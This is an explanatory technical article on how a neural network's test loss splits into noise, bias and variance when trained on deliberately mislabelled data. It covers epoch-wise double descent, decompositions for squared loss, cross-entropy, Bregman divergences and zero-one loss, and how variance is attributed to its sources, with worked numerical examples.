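# Bias and variance of a deep network's test loss during training on noisy labels

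## What do bias, variance and label noise mean for a trained network?

Bias and variance are two parts of the error that a statistical model makes on data it did not see in training. If someone repeats the whole training procedure many times, with new random choices each time, the resulting models' predictions for any one input scatter around a centre. Bias is the error of that centre, and variance is the size of the scatter. Both change as a neural network trains. For decades the accepted account was that bias shrinks and variance grows, so a network gets worse if training goes on too long. Experiments with deliberately wrong training labels have cast doubt on whether this is true in general.

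### Training a classifier

The networks in these experiments are trained for classification, which means assigning each input, usually a small picture, to one of several classes. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, frog, ship and truck.

A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

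$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A loss function measures how bad such a prediction is. Suppose the first class is correct. Cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, is then 0.41. Squared loss, the squared distance between the probabilities and the label written as (1, 0, 0), is 0.18. Zero-one loss is 0 because the most probable class is correct. The average zero-one loss over a test set is the test error, the share of examples the network gets wrong. Most of the networks discussed here train on cross-entropy, even if the experimenter later evaluates them with another loss.

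Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla E$ is the direction in which the loss $E$ rises fastest, and each step moves the weights $w$ a little the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla E(w_t)$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for every step would be slow, so practitioners use a small random batch instead. With batches of 128 images, one epoch (one pass over the training set) takes 391 steps.

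The training loss is the average loss on the training images. A low training loss is weak evidence that the network will do well on new images, because a large network can fit even random labels. The test loss is the average loss on images not used in training, and it is the loss that decomposes into bias and variance.

### Several networks, one image

Training the same kind of network twice on the same task produces two different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. Many training programs also crop and flip the images at random, and graphics processors introduce tiny numerical irregularities. A different sample of training images or a different set of wrong labels would also change the result.

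In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both with the same batches and random crops. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. It is therefore best to think of a trained network as one draw from a distribution of networks that the same procedure could have produced.

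Suppose ten separately trained networks, in two groups of five, classify the same picture of a cat. The invented figures below are the probabilities they give to "cat".

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Group B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The networks in group A agree closely, and all of them are far from the right answer of 1. Their error is nearly all bias. Group B has a better average, so its bias is lower, but any single network from it may be badly wrong, which is what high variance means. Averaging the five outputs would repair much of the error in group B and almost none in group A. (The average is the right centre for squared loss. For zero-one loss the centre is the most common answer.)

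Real networks disagree in this way. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The network classified test image 776 correctly in 36.2 per cent of the runs and image 796 in 60.7 per cent. The most common answer for image 796 is therefore correct, so its bias under zero-one loss is zero and its 39.3 per cent error rate is entirely due to variance.

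This disagreement has very little effect on overall accuracy. Jordan's networks averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points between runs. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of test images. The runs make almost the same number of mistakes, but partly on different images. Variance in the bias–variance sense measures this disagreement on each image, so it can be large even when accuracy barely changes from run to run.

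The definition of variance also depends on what the experimenter redraws between training runs. Jordan redrew only the seed, while others redraw the training images, the wrong labels, or everything at once. A reported variance therefore means little unless the reader knows what was redrawn.

### Wrong labels on purpose

Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. In most experiments it is artificial. Before training, the experimenter picks some of the training images at random, usually 10 to 40 per cent, and replaces their labels with random ones. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) drew the wrong labels only once, so an image of a frog labelled "ship" kept that label in every epoch. For most of their plots, they scored the test set against correct labels. They note that scoring it against equally noisy labels only rescales the curve.

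Noise percentages from different studies are not always comparable, because there are two conventions for replacing labels. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes both. If the replacement must differ from the true label, a noise level of 20 per cent means that 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the replacement may be any of the $c$ classes, some replacements are correct by chance, and the share of wrong labels is the noise level times $(c-1)/c$. With ten classes, a noise level of 20 per cent then means that 18 per cent of the labels are wrong.

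Uniformly random label replacement is called symmetric noise. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts it with asymmetric noise, in which a class tends to be mislabeled as one particular other class, and with instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error also depends on the individual image. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) uses a typical asymmetric scheme for CIFAR-10, which relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs.

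Human labelling errors are more like asymmetric noise than symmetric noise, though not exactly. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9 per cent. When they kept a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one, the error rate rose to 40 per cent. Workers mostly confused similar classes, so symmetric noise at 20 per cent has a realistic error rate but an unrealistic pattern of errors, and results obtained with it may not hold for ordinary human mistakes.

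According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, experimenters add noise to good labels because it amplifies a peak in the test error that is otherwise small and easy to miss. Artificial noise also lets the experimenter know exactly which labels are wrong and track how well the network fits them. Nakkiran and colleagues regard noise as a stand-in for difficulty. They think the important factor is a mismatch between the labels and the functions that the network can easily represent, and they argue that labels set by a fixed rule that merely looked random to the network should have the same effect.

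### The classical view

The standard account of bias and variance in neural networks goes back to *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992). It defines both quantities over all possible training sets of a given size, and begins with two extremes from curve fitting. A curve that runs through every noisy data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance but very likely a large bias. Useful methods lie between these extremes.

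Their experiment on training time used 1,200 handwritten digits of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with 20 per cent probability, which added noise to the images but left the labels correct. They trained a network with four hidden units (units between input and output) on many different sets of 200 digits (usually 50 sets) and tested it on 600 held-out digits. Each step of gradient descent used the full training set, so one iteration was one epoch.

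During training, bias fell steadily and variance rose steadily. Their sum, the total error, reached its lowest point after about 100 iterations and then grew, even though the fit to the training data kept improving. This textbook U-shaped curve is the argument for early stopping, which means ending training before the network fully fits its training set.

More hidden units had broadly the same effect as more training time: lower bias and higher variance. Bias falls because a larger network can better represent the right function, and variance rises because it can also represent the accidents of its particular training set. However, variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. Geman and colleagues attributed this to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping training early. That was a reasonable explanation in 1992, when the four-unit network had only about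 1,100 weights and nobody could test a network with a thousand times as many.

### Epoch-wise double descent

Nakkiran and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, that differed in width, the number of filters per layer. They used CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the training labels wrong. They trained the networks for up to 4,000 epochs with Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, and used no penalties on large weights or other explicit measures against overfitting.

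How test error changed during training depended on the network's size. In networks too small to fit the training labels, it kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit them, it followed the classical U-shaped curve. In large networks, it fell, rose to a peak at about the time the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues named this epoch-wise double descent. With 10 per cent label noise, the test error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum, in which case stopping when the error first rose would have given a worse network.

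To describe where the peak falls, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this number. They hypothesize that the peak occurs when the number roughly equals the size of the training set, and that training beyond that point helps again. They admit that the hypothesis is informal and that they have no principled way to set the threshold for "nearly zero".

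The effect persisted when the optimiser or learning-rate schedule changed, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not observe it in any of their settings without added label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no second descent at any network width when fewer than 2.5 per cent of the labels were noisy. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise showed the effect only above a certain width.

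Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) give a finer timeline in a replication, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained three fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with 30 per cent label noise. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network fitted only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also fitted the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks also came to fit the wrong labels, over as many as a million epochs, but their test loss never made a second descent, so fitting the noise is evidently not enough to cause one.

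In the classical view, test loss rises midway through training because the network fits wrong labels. A different set of wrong labels would have produced a different network, so variance increases. The second fall in test loss is harder to explain. If variance only grows, test loss can fall again only if bias drops faster than variance rises, but in the classical view little bias remains this late in training.

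Nakkiran and colleagues did not split their test error into bias and variance, but one of their experiments suggests how variance changes with network size. They trained five networks, each with its own random draw of wrong labels, and had them vote on each test image. Voting helped most when the networks were just large enough to fit their training sets. Since voting mainly removes variance, variance was probably high at that size and lower in bigger networks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, measured variance across epochs instead of sizes. Under zero-one loss, they found that it eventually fell, for reasons they called unclear. Variance may therefore not keep growing for as long as a network trains on wrong labels.

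## How does squared loss split when the training labels are noisy?

For squared loss, the expected test loss is a sum, and variance, which may fall late in training, is one of its terms. Deriving the sum takes only a few lines of algebra and assumes nothing about the network or how long it has trained, so the sum holds at each epoch.

### The three terms

Take a single test image. Let $f$ be the vector of class probabilities that one training run produces for it, and let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over all the runs that the procedure could have produced. Let $y$ be the label against which the experimenter scores the prediction, and $\bar y$ the average label the image would get if someone labelled it over and over. Adding and subtracting the two averages gives

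$$f-y=(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-\bar y)+(\bar y-y)$$

The squared length of this sum is the sum of the three squared lengths, plus twice the inner product of each pair of brackets. These cross terms all average to zero. The middle bracket is the same in every run, and each of the others averages to zero, so its products with them do too. That leaves the product of $f-\bar f$ and $\bar y-y$, which are both random. But the training run and the test label are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is zero. Hence

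$$\mathbb{E}\|f-y\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar y\|^2}_{\text{irreducible noise}}+\underbrace{\|\bar f-\bar y\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The test loss splits into the same terms, each averaged over the test images. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) give this form of the split for classifiers in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*.

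### Noise in the test labels and noise in the training labels

If the test labels are correct, $y$ always equals $\bar y$ and the irreducible noise is zero. If they are noisy, the irreducible noise is positive and no predictor can reduce it. The bias is then measured against the average noisy label instead of the correct label. The variance is the same in both cases because it does not involve the test label.

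A test image usually has only one label, which is not enough to compute $\bar y$. Neal and colleagues use the given label instead, which they note assumes that the test labels contain no noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines squared bias directly against $y$, so any noise in the test labels counts as bias.

When the test labels are correct, noise in the training labels adds no irreducible noise. It affects the loss through the predictions, in a way that depends on the kind of noise. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) analyses a linear model whose numerical labels have random errors that average to zero. The model's predictions are linear in the labels, so the errors cancel in the average prediction and the noise affects only the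 variance. Errors in class labels do not cancel. Replacing the label of a frog can only take weight away from "frog", so the average label shifts, and the average prediction may shift with it.

### An example with ten classes

Suppose there are ten classes and 20 per cent of the labels are replaced with a class drawn uniformly from all ten, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Then 18 per cent of the labels are wrong, so the mean noisy label is a vector with 0.82 on the true class and 0.02 on each of the other nine.

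Consider a predictor that always outputs this mean. It has no variance, and its squared bias against the correct label is

$$(1-0.82)^2+9\times 0.02^2=0.036$$

A network that copies a single noisy label, drawn afresh in each run, has the same average output, so its squared bias is also 0.036. It is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and two different label vectors are a squared distance of 2 apart, so its expected loss is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. The variance is the remaining 0.324.

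If a predictor instead averages $k$ independent noisy labels, its bias stays the same and its variance is $0.324/k$. With nine labels, the variance is 0.036, equal to the squared bias. Averaging more labels can lower the expected loss by only 0.036 at most.

| Prediction | Squared bias (correct labels) | Variance | Loss on correct test labels | Loss on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |
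| Mean noisy label | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.324 |
| One noisy label | 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Average of nine noisy labels | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.360 |

The last column adds irreducible noise of 0.324 and measures bias against the mean noisy label. On noisy test labels, predicting the mean noisy label gives a lower squared loss than predicting the correct label, so the choice of test labels can change which predictor looks better. Nakkiran and colleagues remark that noisy test labels merely rescale the curve, which is true of test error but not of squared loss.

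For a noise level $p$ and $c$ classes, the same calculation gives the copying predictor

$$\text{squared bias}=p^2\,\frac{c-1}{c},\qquad \text{variance}=p(2-p)\,\frac{c-1}{c}$$

When a network copies noisy labels, its squared bias grows with the square of the noise level, while its variance is roughly proportional to the noise level when that level is low. With ten classes and a noise level of 10 per cent, squared bias is 0.009 and variance is 0.171. At 40 per cent, they are 0.144 and 0.576. Most of the added loss therefore comes from variance, particularly when noise is rare.

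No trained network behaves exactly like any of these predictors. A new test image has no training label to copy, though a network that has memorised a wrong label may repeat it on similar images. The closest real method is nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the $k$ training examples most like the new one. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives its variance as the noise variance divided by $k$, as in the example. But real neighbours do not all share the new image's true class, so bias also depends on $k$. In Curth's simulation, averaging a few neighbours gave lower bias and variance on new inputs than using only the nearest one.

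The derivation fails if the experimenter scores a network on its own training labels, because prediction and label are then no longer independent. The cross term becomes minus twice the covariance between them. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the matching formula for regression, in which this term is the entire difference between the training loss and the loss on fresh labels for the same inputs. A network that fits every noisy training label exactly is a copying predictor on those images. Its loss against fresh noisy labels is 0.648, and subtracting twice the covariance, 2 × 0.324, gives a training loss of zero.

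### Where the variance comes from

Averaging $k$ copies divides the variance by $k$ only if the copies are independent. If each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is the original variance times $\rho+(1-\rho)/k$, which is never less than $\rho$ times the original for any $k$. Networks that share a training set are correlated in this way because they also share its wrong labels. How much averaging can help therefore depends on where the variance comes from.

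Three sources matter here: which images are in the training set ($X$), which of their labels are wrong and what replaced them ($L$), and the initialisation ($P$, for parameters), which here includes the order of the batches and any other randomness in training. The law of total variance separates one source from the rest. If $D$ stands for the complete training set, images and labels together, then

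$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid D]\big)$$

where the variance of a vector means its expected squared distance from its mean. The proof repeats the earlier trick. Write $f-\bar f$ as $(f-\mathbb{E}[f\mid D])+(\mathbb{E}[f\mid D]-\bar f)$. For any given training set, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant, so the cross term vanishes.

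Neal and colleagues call $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)]$ the variance due to optimisation, which is the spread between runs on the same training set, averaged over training sets. They call $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid D])$ the variance due to sampling, which is the spread between training sets that would remain after averaging infinitely many runs on each. To estimate the two, they trained 100 networks of each size, with ten runs on each of ten training sets.

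Applying the law twice separates all three sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_L(f\mid P,X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_L f\mid X)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}_{L,P}f\big)$$

One way to split the variance is to average out the labels, then the initialisation, then the images, and record how much the variance falls at each step. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) used this order in *Double Trouble in Double Descent* and concluded that the labels and the initialisation cause the peak in test error when a model can only just fit its training set.

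### Why the order matters

An invented example with two sources shows the weakness of such a sequence. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of training images and two equally likely initialisations, and all the labels are correct. The table gives the probability that each resulting network assigns to the true class of one test image.

| | Initialisation 1 | Initialisation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
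| Image set 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Image set 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The variance of the four numbers is 0.11. Averaging over initialisations first gives 0.5 and 0.3, whose variance is 0.01, so the images cause 0.01 of the variance and the initialisation causes the other 0.10. Averaging over the images first attributes 0.10 to the images and 0.01 to the initialisation. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what makes the network unreliable.

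The disputed 0.09 belongs to neither source alone. It arises because the better initialisation for one image set is the worse one for the other. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give this interaction a term of its own:

$$V_X=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X]),\quad V_P=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid P]),\quad V_{PX}=\mathrm{Var}(f)-V_X-V_P$$

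In the example, these are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and their definition doesn't depend on the order of the sources. Three sources give seven terms: one for each source, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The term for a set of sources is the variance they jointly explain minus the terms for all smaller sets within it. Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only split that treats the sources alike and whose terms, for every subset of sources, add up to the variance that subset explains. Statisticians call this method analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

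The terms are never negative, provided the sources are independent. For two sources, write $f(P,X)$ for the prediction and let $P'$ and $X'$ be independent fresh draws. Then

$$V_{PX}=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big\|f(P,X)+f(P',X')-f(P',X)-f(P,X')\big\|^2$$

which is an average of squares. Symmetric label noise meets the condition because the replacements ignore the images. Human errors do not, since people mislabel some pictures more often than others. The split still works if $L$ stands for the random numbers that decide each error, given the image, instead of for the errors themselves.

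Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, show how much the order of averaging can matter in a two-layer linear network with a random first layer. In some settings, the images look like the main source of variance when the labels are averaged out first, then the images, then the initialisation, but swapping the last two steps makes the initialisation look like the main source. This happens because the images and initialisation interact strongly, and the variance from their interaction is attributed to whichever of the two is averaged out first. The figures of d'Ascoli and colleagues are therefore sound, but their conclusion about initialisation partly reflects the order they chose.

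For wrong labels the ambiguity is easier to avoid. The variance from labels is naturally the sum of the four terms that involve $L$:

$$V_L+V_{XL}+V_{PL}+V_{PXL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_L(f\mid P,X)\big]$$

This is how much the predictions vary when only the wrong labels change. The figure is the same for any order of averaging that starts with the labels.

The term $V_L$ on its own would be a poor measure of the noise's effect. In both Lin and Dobriban's model and Adlam and Pennington's, it is exactly zero in the limit of large data sets, and the noise acts only through its interactions. Suppose the list of errors assigns the label "ship" to training example 17. If example 17 is a different picture in each training set, the error pushes the prediction for a given test image in no consistent direction, so it does harm only in combination with a particular picture.

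The symmetric split also gives the exact effect of averaging. Suppose someone trains a network from each of $k_P$ initialisations on each of $k_D$ independent training sets and averages the predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that this divides $V_P$ by $k_P$, terms involving only the images or labels by $k_D$, and interactions between the initialisation and the data by $k_Pk_D$. Averaging over many initialisations would cut the variance in the example from 0.11 to 0.01, and so would averaging over many image sets.

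A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits a prediction's uncertainty into a part from data sampling and a part from randomness in training, and shows that a deep ensemble captures only the part from training. If the networks also share the same wrong labels, their disagreement doesn't include $V_L$ or $V_{XL}$, and they may agree on a wrong answer that a different draw of wrong labels would have changed.

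*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) examines networks that map functions to functions, and splits the variance in the models' overall error between initialisation and training set. The resulting shares are not shares of the variance discussed here, because two models can have the same overall error and still disagree on individual inputs, as Jordan's image classifiers did.

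### Random and fixed design

Studies also differ in whether they redraw the training images. In a random design, the average prediction $\bar f$ is taken over training sets that differ in both images and labels, while in a fixed design only the labels change. Yang and colleagues use random design and contrast it with earlier theoretical work that used fixed design. Early in their preprint they write that fixed design tends to have larger bias and smaller variance, but later they write the reverse.

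The law of total variance settles the matter. With correct test labels, the squared bias in a fixed design, averaged over possible sets of training images, is

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big\|\mathbb{E}[f\mid X]-y\big\|^2=\|\bar f-y\|^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X]\big)$$

The fixed-design squared bias is the random-design squared bias plus the variance due to the images. The fixed-design variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X)]$, which is smaller than the random-design variance by the same amount. Holding the images fixed therefore moves variance into bias and leaves their sum unchanged.

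The same thing happens to any other source that the experimenter holds fixed. For the two-by-two example, looking only at the probability of the true class, the possibilities are:

| What changes between runs | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and initialisation | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Initialisation only | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Images only | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Neither | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

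The bias increases on average, but not for every set of images. With image set 1 fixed, the average prediction is 0.5 and the squared bias is 0.25, below the random-design figure of 0.36. With image set 2 fixed, the squared bias is 0.49.

Researchers disagree about which convention is best. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, attribute much of the conflict between published bias curves to non-standard definitions. They compute bias by averaging over training sets while keeping the initialisation fixed. They argue that averaging over the initialisation too gives the bias of an ensemble, not of the single network that people use. Adlam and Pennington prefer to average over every source of randomness, because bias then contains no variance terms and measures only how far the method's average prediction is from the truth. The choice of convention doesn't change the total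 loss, but a rise in "bias" during training under one convention could be a rise in variance under another.

"Fixed design" has another meaning in statistics. In Rosset and Tibshirani's Fixed-X setting, the test inputs are also identical to the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels. Their Random-X setting uses new test inputs but still conditions bias and variance on the training inputs, so it is a fixed design in Yang and colleagues' sense. The difference matters for double descent. Curth points out that in the Fixed-X setting, any model that fits its noisy training labels exactly has the same error, made up of zero bias, variance equal to the noise, and irreducible noise of the same size. This total is the copying predictor's error of 0.648. It is the same however the model was trained, so once a network fits every label exactly, further epochs cannot lower it, and a second descent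 at that stage can appear only on new images.

Yang and colleagues note that a fixed-design average is usually impossible to estimate for natural data, because each training image comes with one label and nobody can draw another from the same distribution. With artificial noise, an experimenter who has the correct labels can corrupt them repeatedly for the same 50,000 images. If the images and the initialisation are held fixed, the spread of the resulting predictions is the variance from labels.

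## How do cross-entropy and zero-one loss split?

Squared loss splits into bias and variance around the average prediction, but cross-entropy and zero-one loss need different centres. With the right centre, the bias and variance of cross-entropy still add up to the expected loss. Those of zero-one loss do not, because disagreement between training runs sometimes lowers the error.

### The central prediction for cross-entropy

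The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a probability vector $f$ is from another probability vector $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{f_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two vectors are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. If $q$ is a one-hot label, only the labelled class $c$ contributes, and the divergence is $-\log f_c$, which is the cross-entropy. A split of the KL divergence is therefore also a split of the cross-entropy.

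The central prediction $f^*$ is the probability vector that minimises $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f^*\|f)$, the average divergence to the individual runs. Zhang and colleagues find it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which forces the probabilities to sum to one. Setting the derivative for each class to zero gives

$$\log f^*_k+1-\mathbb{E}\log f_k-\lambda=0$$

so $\log f^*_k$ is the average log probability of class $k$ plus a constant that is the same for every class. Hence

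$$f^*_k=\frac{1}{Z}\exp(\mathbb{E}\log f_k),\qquad Z=\sum_j\exp(\mathbb{E}\log f_j)$$

The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. The central prediction is therefore the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Averaging the runs' scores and applying softmax gives the same vector, because each run's log probabilities are its scores minus a constant that is the same for every class.

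With this centre, the average of $\log(f^*_k/f_k)$ over the runs is $-\log Z$ for every class. Taking the labelled class gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log f_c]=\underbrace{-\log f^*_c}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{(-\log Z)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is $\mathrm{KL}(y\|f^*)$. If we weight the classes by $f^*_k$ instead of by the label, we find that $-\log Z$ also equals $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f^*\|f)$, the average loss between the centre and the runs, so we call it the variance. It is never negative, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean, and it is zero only if all the runs agree. Heskes (1998) derived a split of this kind for KL divergences and log-likelihoods in *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*.

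The five networks of group B in the first section gave "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. If all the other classes are merged into one, the geometric means are 0.429 for "cat" and 0.222 for the merged class. Their sum $Z$ is 0.651, so the central prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.429/0.651 = 0.659. The bias is 0.417 and the variance 0.429, which add up to 0.846, the average cross-entropy of the five networks.

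Wrong training labels can make variance a larger share of the loss in this split than in the squared-loss split. The network from the earlier example copies one noisy label per run, with ten classes and a noise level of 20 per cent. Its cross-entropy is infinite, because in 18 per cent of runs it gives the true class a probability of zero. If it instead gives the copied label 0.991 and every other class 0.001, the ordinary average over runs gives the true class 0.813, but the central prediction gives it 0.965. The bias is then 0.035 and the variance 1.215, so variance makes up 97 per cent of the loss, compared with 90 per cent for squared loss.

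These figures depend on the network's confidence as well as the labels. If the network gave the copied label 0.91 and every other class 0.01, the bias would be 0.218 and the variance 0.688, even though it would make the same mistakes.

### Bregman divergences

Squared loss and cross-entropy split for the same reason: both belong to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex function $F$, which means that its graph lies above every tangent except at the point where they touch. The divergence between a label $y$ and a prediction $f$ is the height of the graph at $y$ above the tangent drawn at $f$:

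$$D_F(y,f)=F(y)-F(f)-\nabla F(f)\cdot(y-f)$$

With $F(x)=\|x\|^2$ this is the squared distance. With $F(x)=\sum_k x_k\log x_k$ and probabilities that sum to one, it is the KL divergence.

Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the expected loss for any Bregman divergence is the sum of noise, bias and variance. The central label is always the ordinary average of the labels. The central prediction satisfies

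$$\nabla F(f^*)=\mathbb{E}\,\nabla F(f)$$

The central prediction comes from applying the gradient of $F$ to each prediction, averaging the results, and applying the inverse of the gradient. For squared loss the gradient is $2f$, so the result is the ordinary average. For KL divergence the gradient is $\log f+1$, so one averages the logarithms, exponentiates, and divides by $Z$ to make the probabilities sum to one.

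For a fixed label, the proof starts from the sum of bias and variance. The terms in $F(f^*)$ cancel, leaving

$$F(y)-\mathbb{E}F(f)-\nabla F(f^*)\cdot(y-f^*)-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(f)\cdot(f^*-f)\big]$$

If we replace $\nabla F(f^*)$ with $\mathbb{E}\,\nabla F(f)$, the last two terms combine into $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(f)\cdot(y-f)]$, and the whole expression becomes the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}\,D_F(y,f)$. Pfau first posted this derivation on a personal website in 2013. In the 2025 version, Pfau acknowledges that the result was already known and adds the earlier references.

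If the test labels are noisy, cross-entropy has an extra noise term equal to the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. This term is 0.867 in the ten-class example. Cross-entropy thus uses the ordinary mean as the centre of the labels and the geometric mean as the centre of the predictions.

Variance can also be split by source for any Bregman divergence. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove a law of total variance for the whole family in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, with central predictions in place of ordinary averages. Holding the training images fixed therefore moves variance into bias here too.

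### Why averaging probabilities can change the bias

Under squared loss, averaging several independent networks reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the effect depends on what is averaged. Adlam and colleagues show that averaging log probabilities and then rescaling preserves the bias and does not increase the variance. Ensembles usually average the probabilities themselves, which also does not increase the variance but can raise or lower the bias, because it changes the central prediction.

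Their example has two equally likely predictions, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The central prediction gives the first class a probability of 0.710. Averaging the probabilities from two independent runs gives that class 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6, with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter, and the central prediction becomes 0.705. The variance falls from 0.025 to 0.012. The bias rises from 0.342 to 0.349 if the first class is correct, but falls from 1.238 to 1.221 if the second class is correct.

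The effect can be much larger when the runs disagree strongly. Suppose the five probabilities in group B are equally likely outcomes of training. An average over very many runs gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and has no variance, but its bias is 0.511, up from 0.417. Averaging lowers the expected loss by 0.335, less than the variance of 0.429. So the improvement from a large ensemble equals the variance under squared loss, but only approximates it under cross-entropy.

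One very confident mistake can have the opposite effect. If nine runs in ten give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it one in a million, the central prediction is only 0.645, while the ordinary average is 0.81. Averaging probabilities then cuts the bias from 0.439 to 0.211. Because $-\log$ is convex, the ensemble's expected loss is never higher than a single network's, but averaging can change the bias as well as the variance.

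### Majority votes and zero-one loss

For zero-one loss, Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, keeps the same definitions of central prediction, bias and variance and works out how they combine. The central prediction is the majority vote, though with three or more classes the winner may have less than half of the votes. If the test labels are correct, the bias is 0 when the vote is right and 1 when it is wrong, and the variance is the share of runs that disagree with the vote. The error is

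$$\text{error}=\text{bias}+\beta\times\text{variance}$$

When the vote is right, every run that disagrees with it is wrong, so $\beta=1$. When the vote is wrong, a run can be right only by disagreeing with it, and $\beta$ is minus the probability that a run that disagrees is right.

Suppose ten networks classify an image whose true class is A. Four predict A, five predict B and one predicts C. The vote goes to B, so the bias is 1. Half the networks disagree with the vote, so the variance is 0.5. Four of those five are right, so $\beta$ is −0.8 and the error is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If all ten agreed with the vote, the error would be 1.

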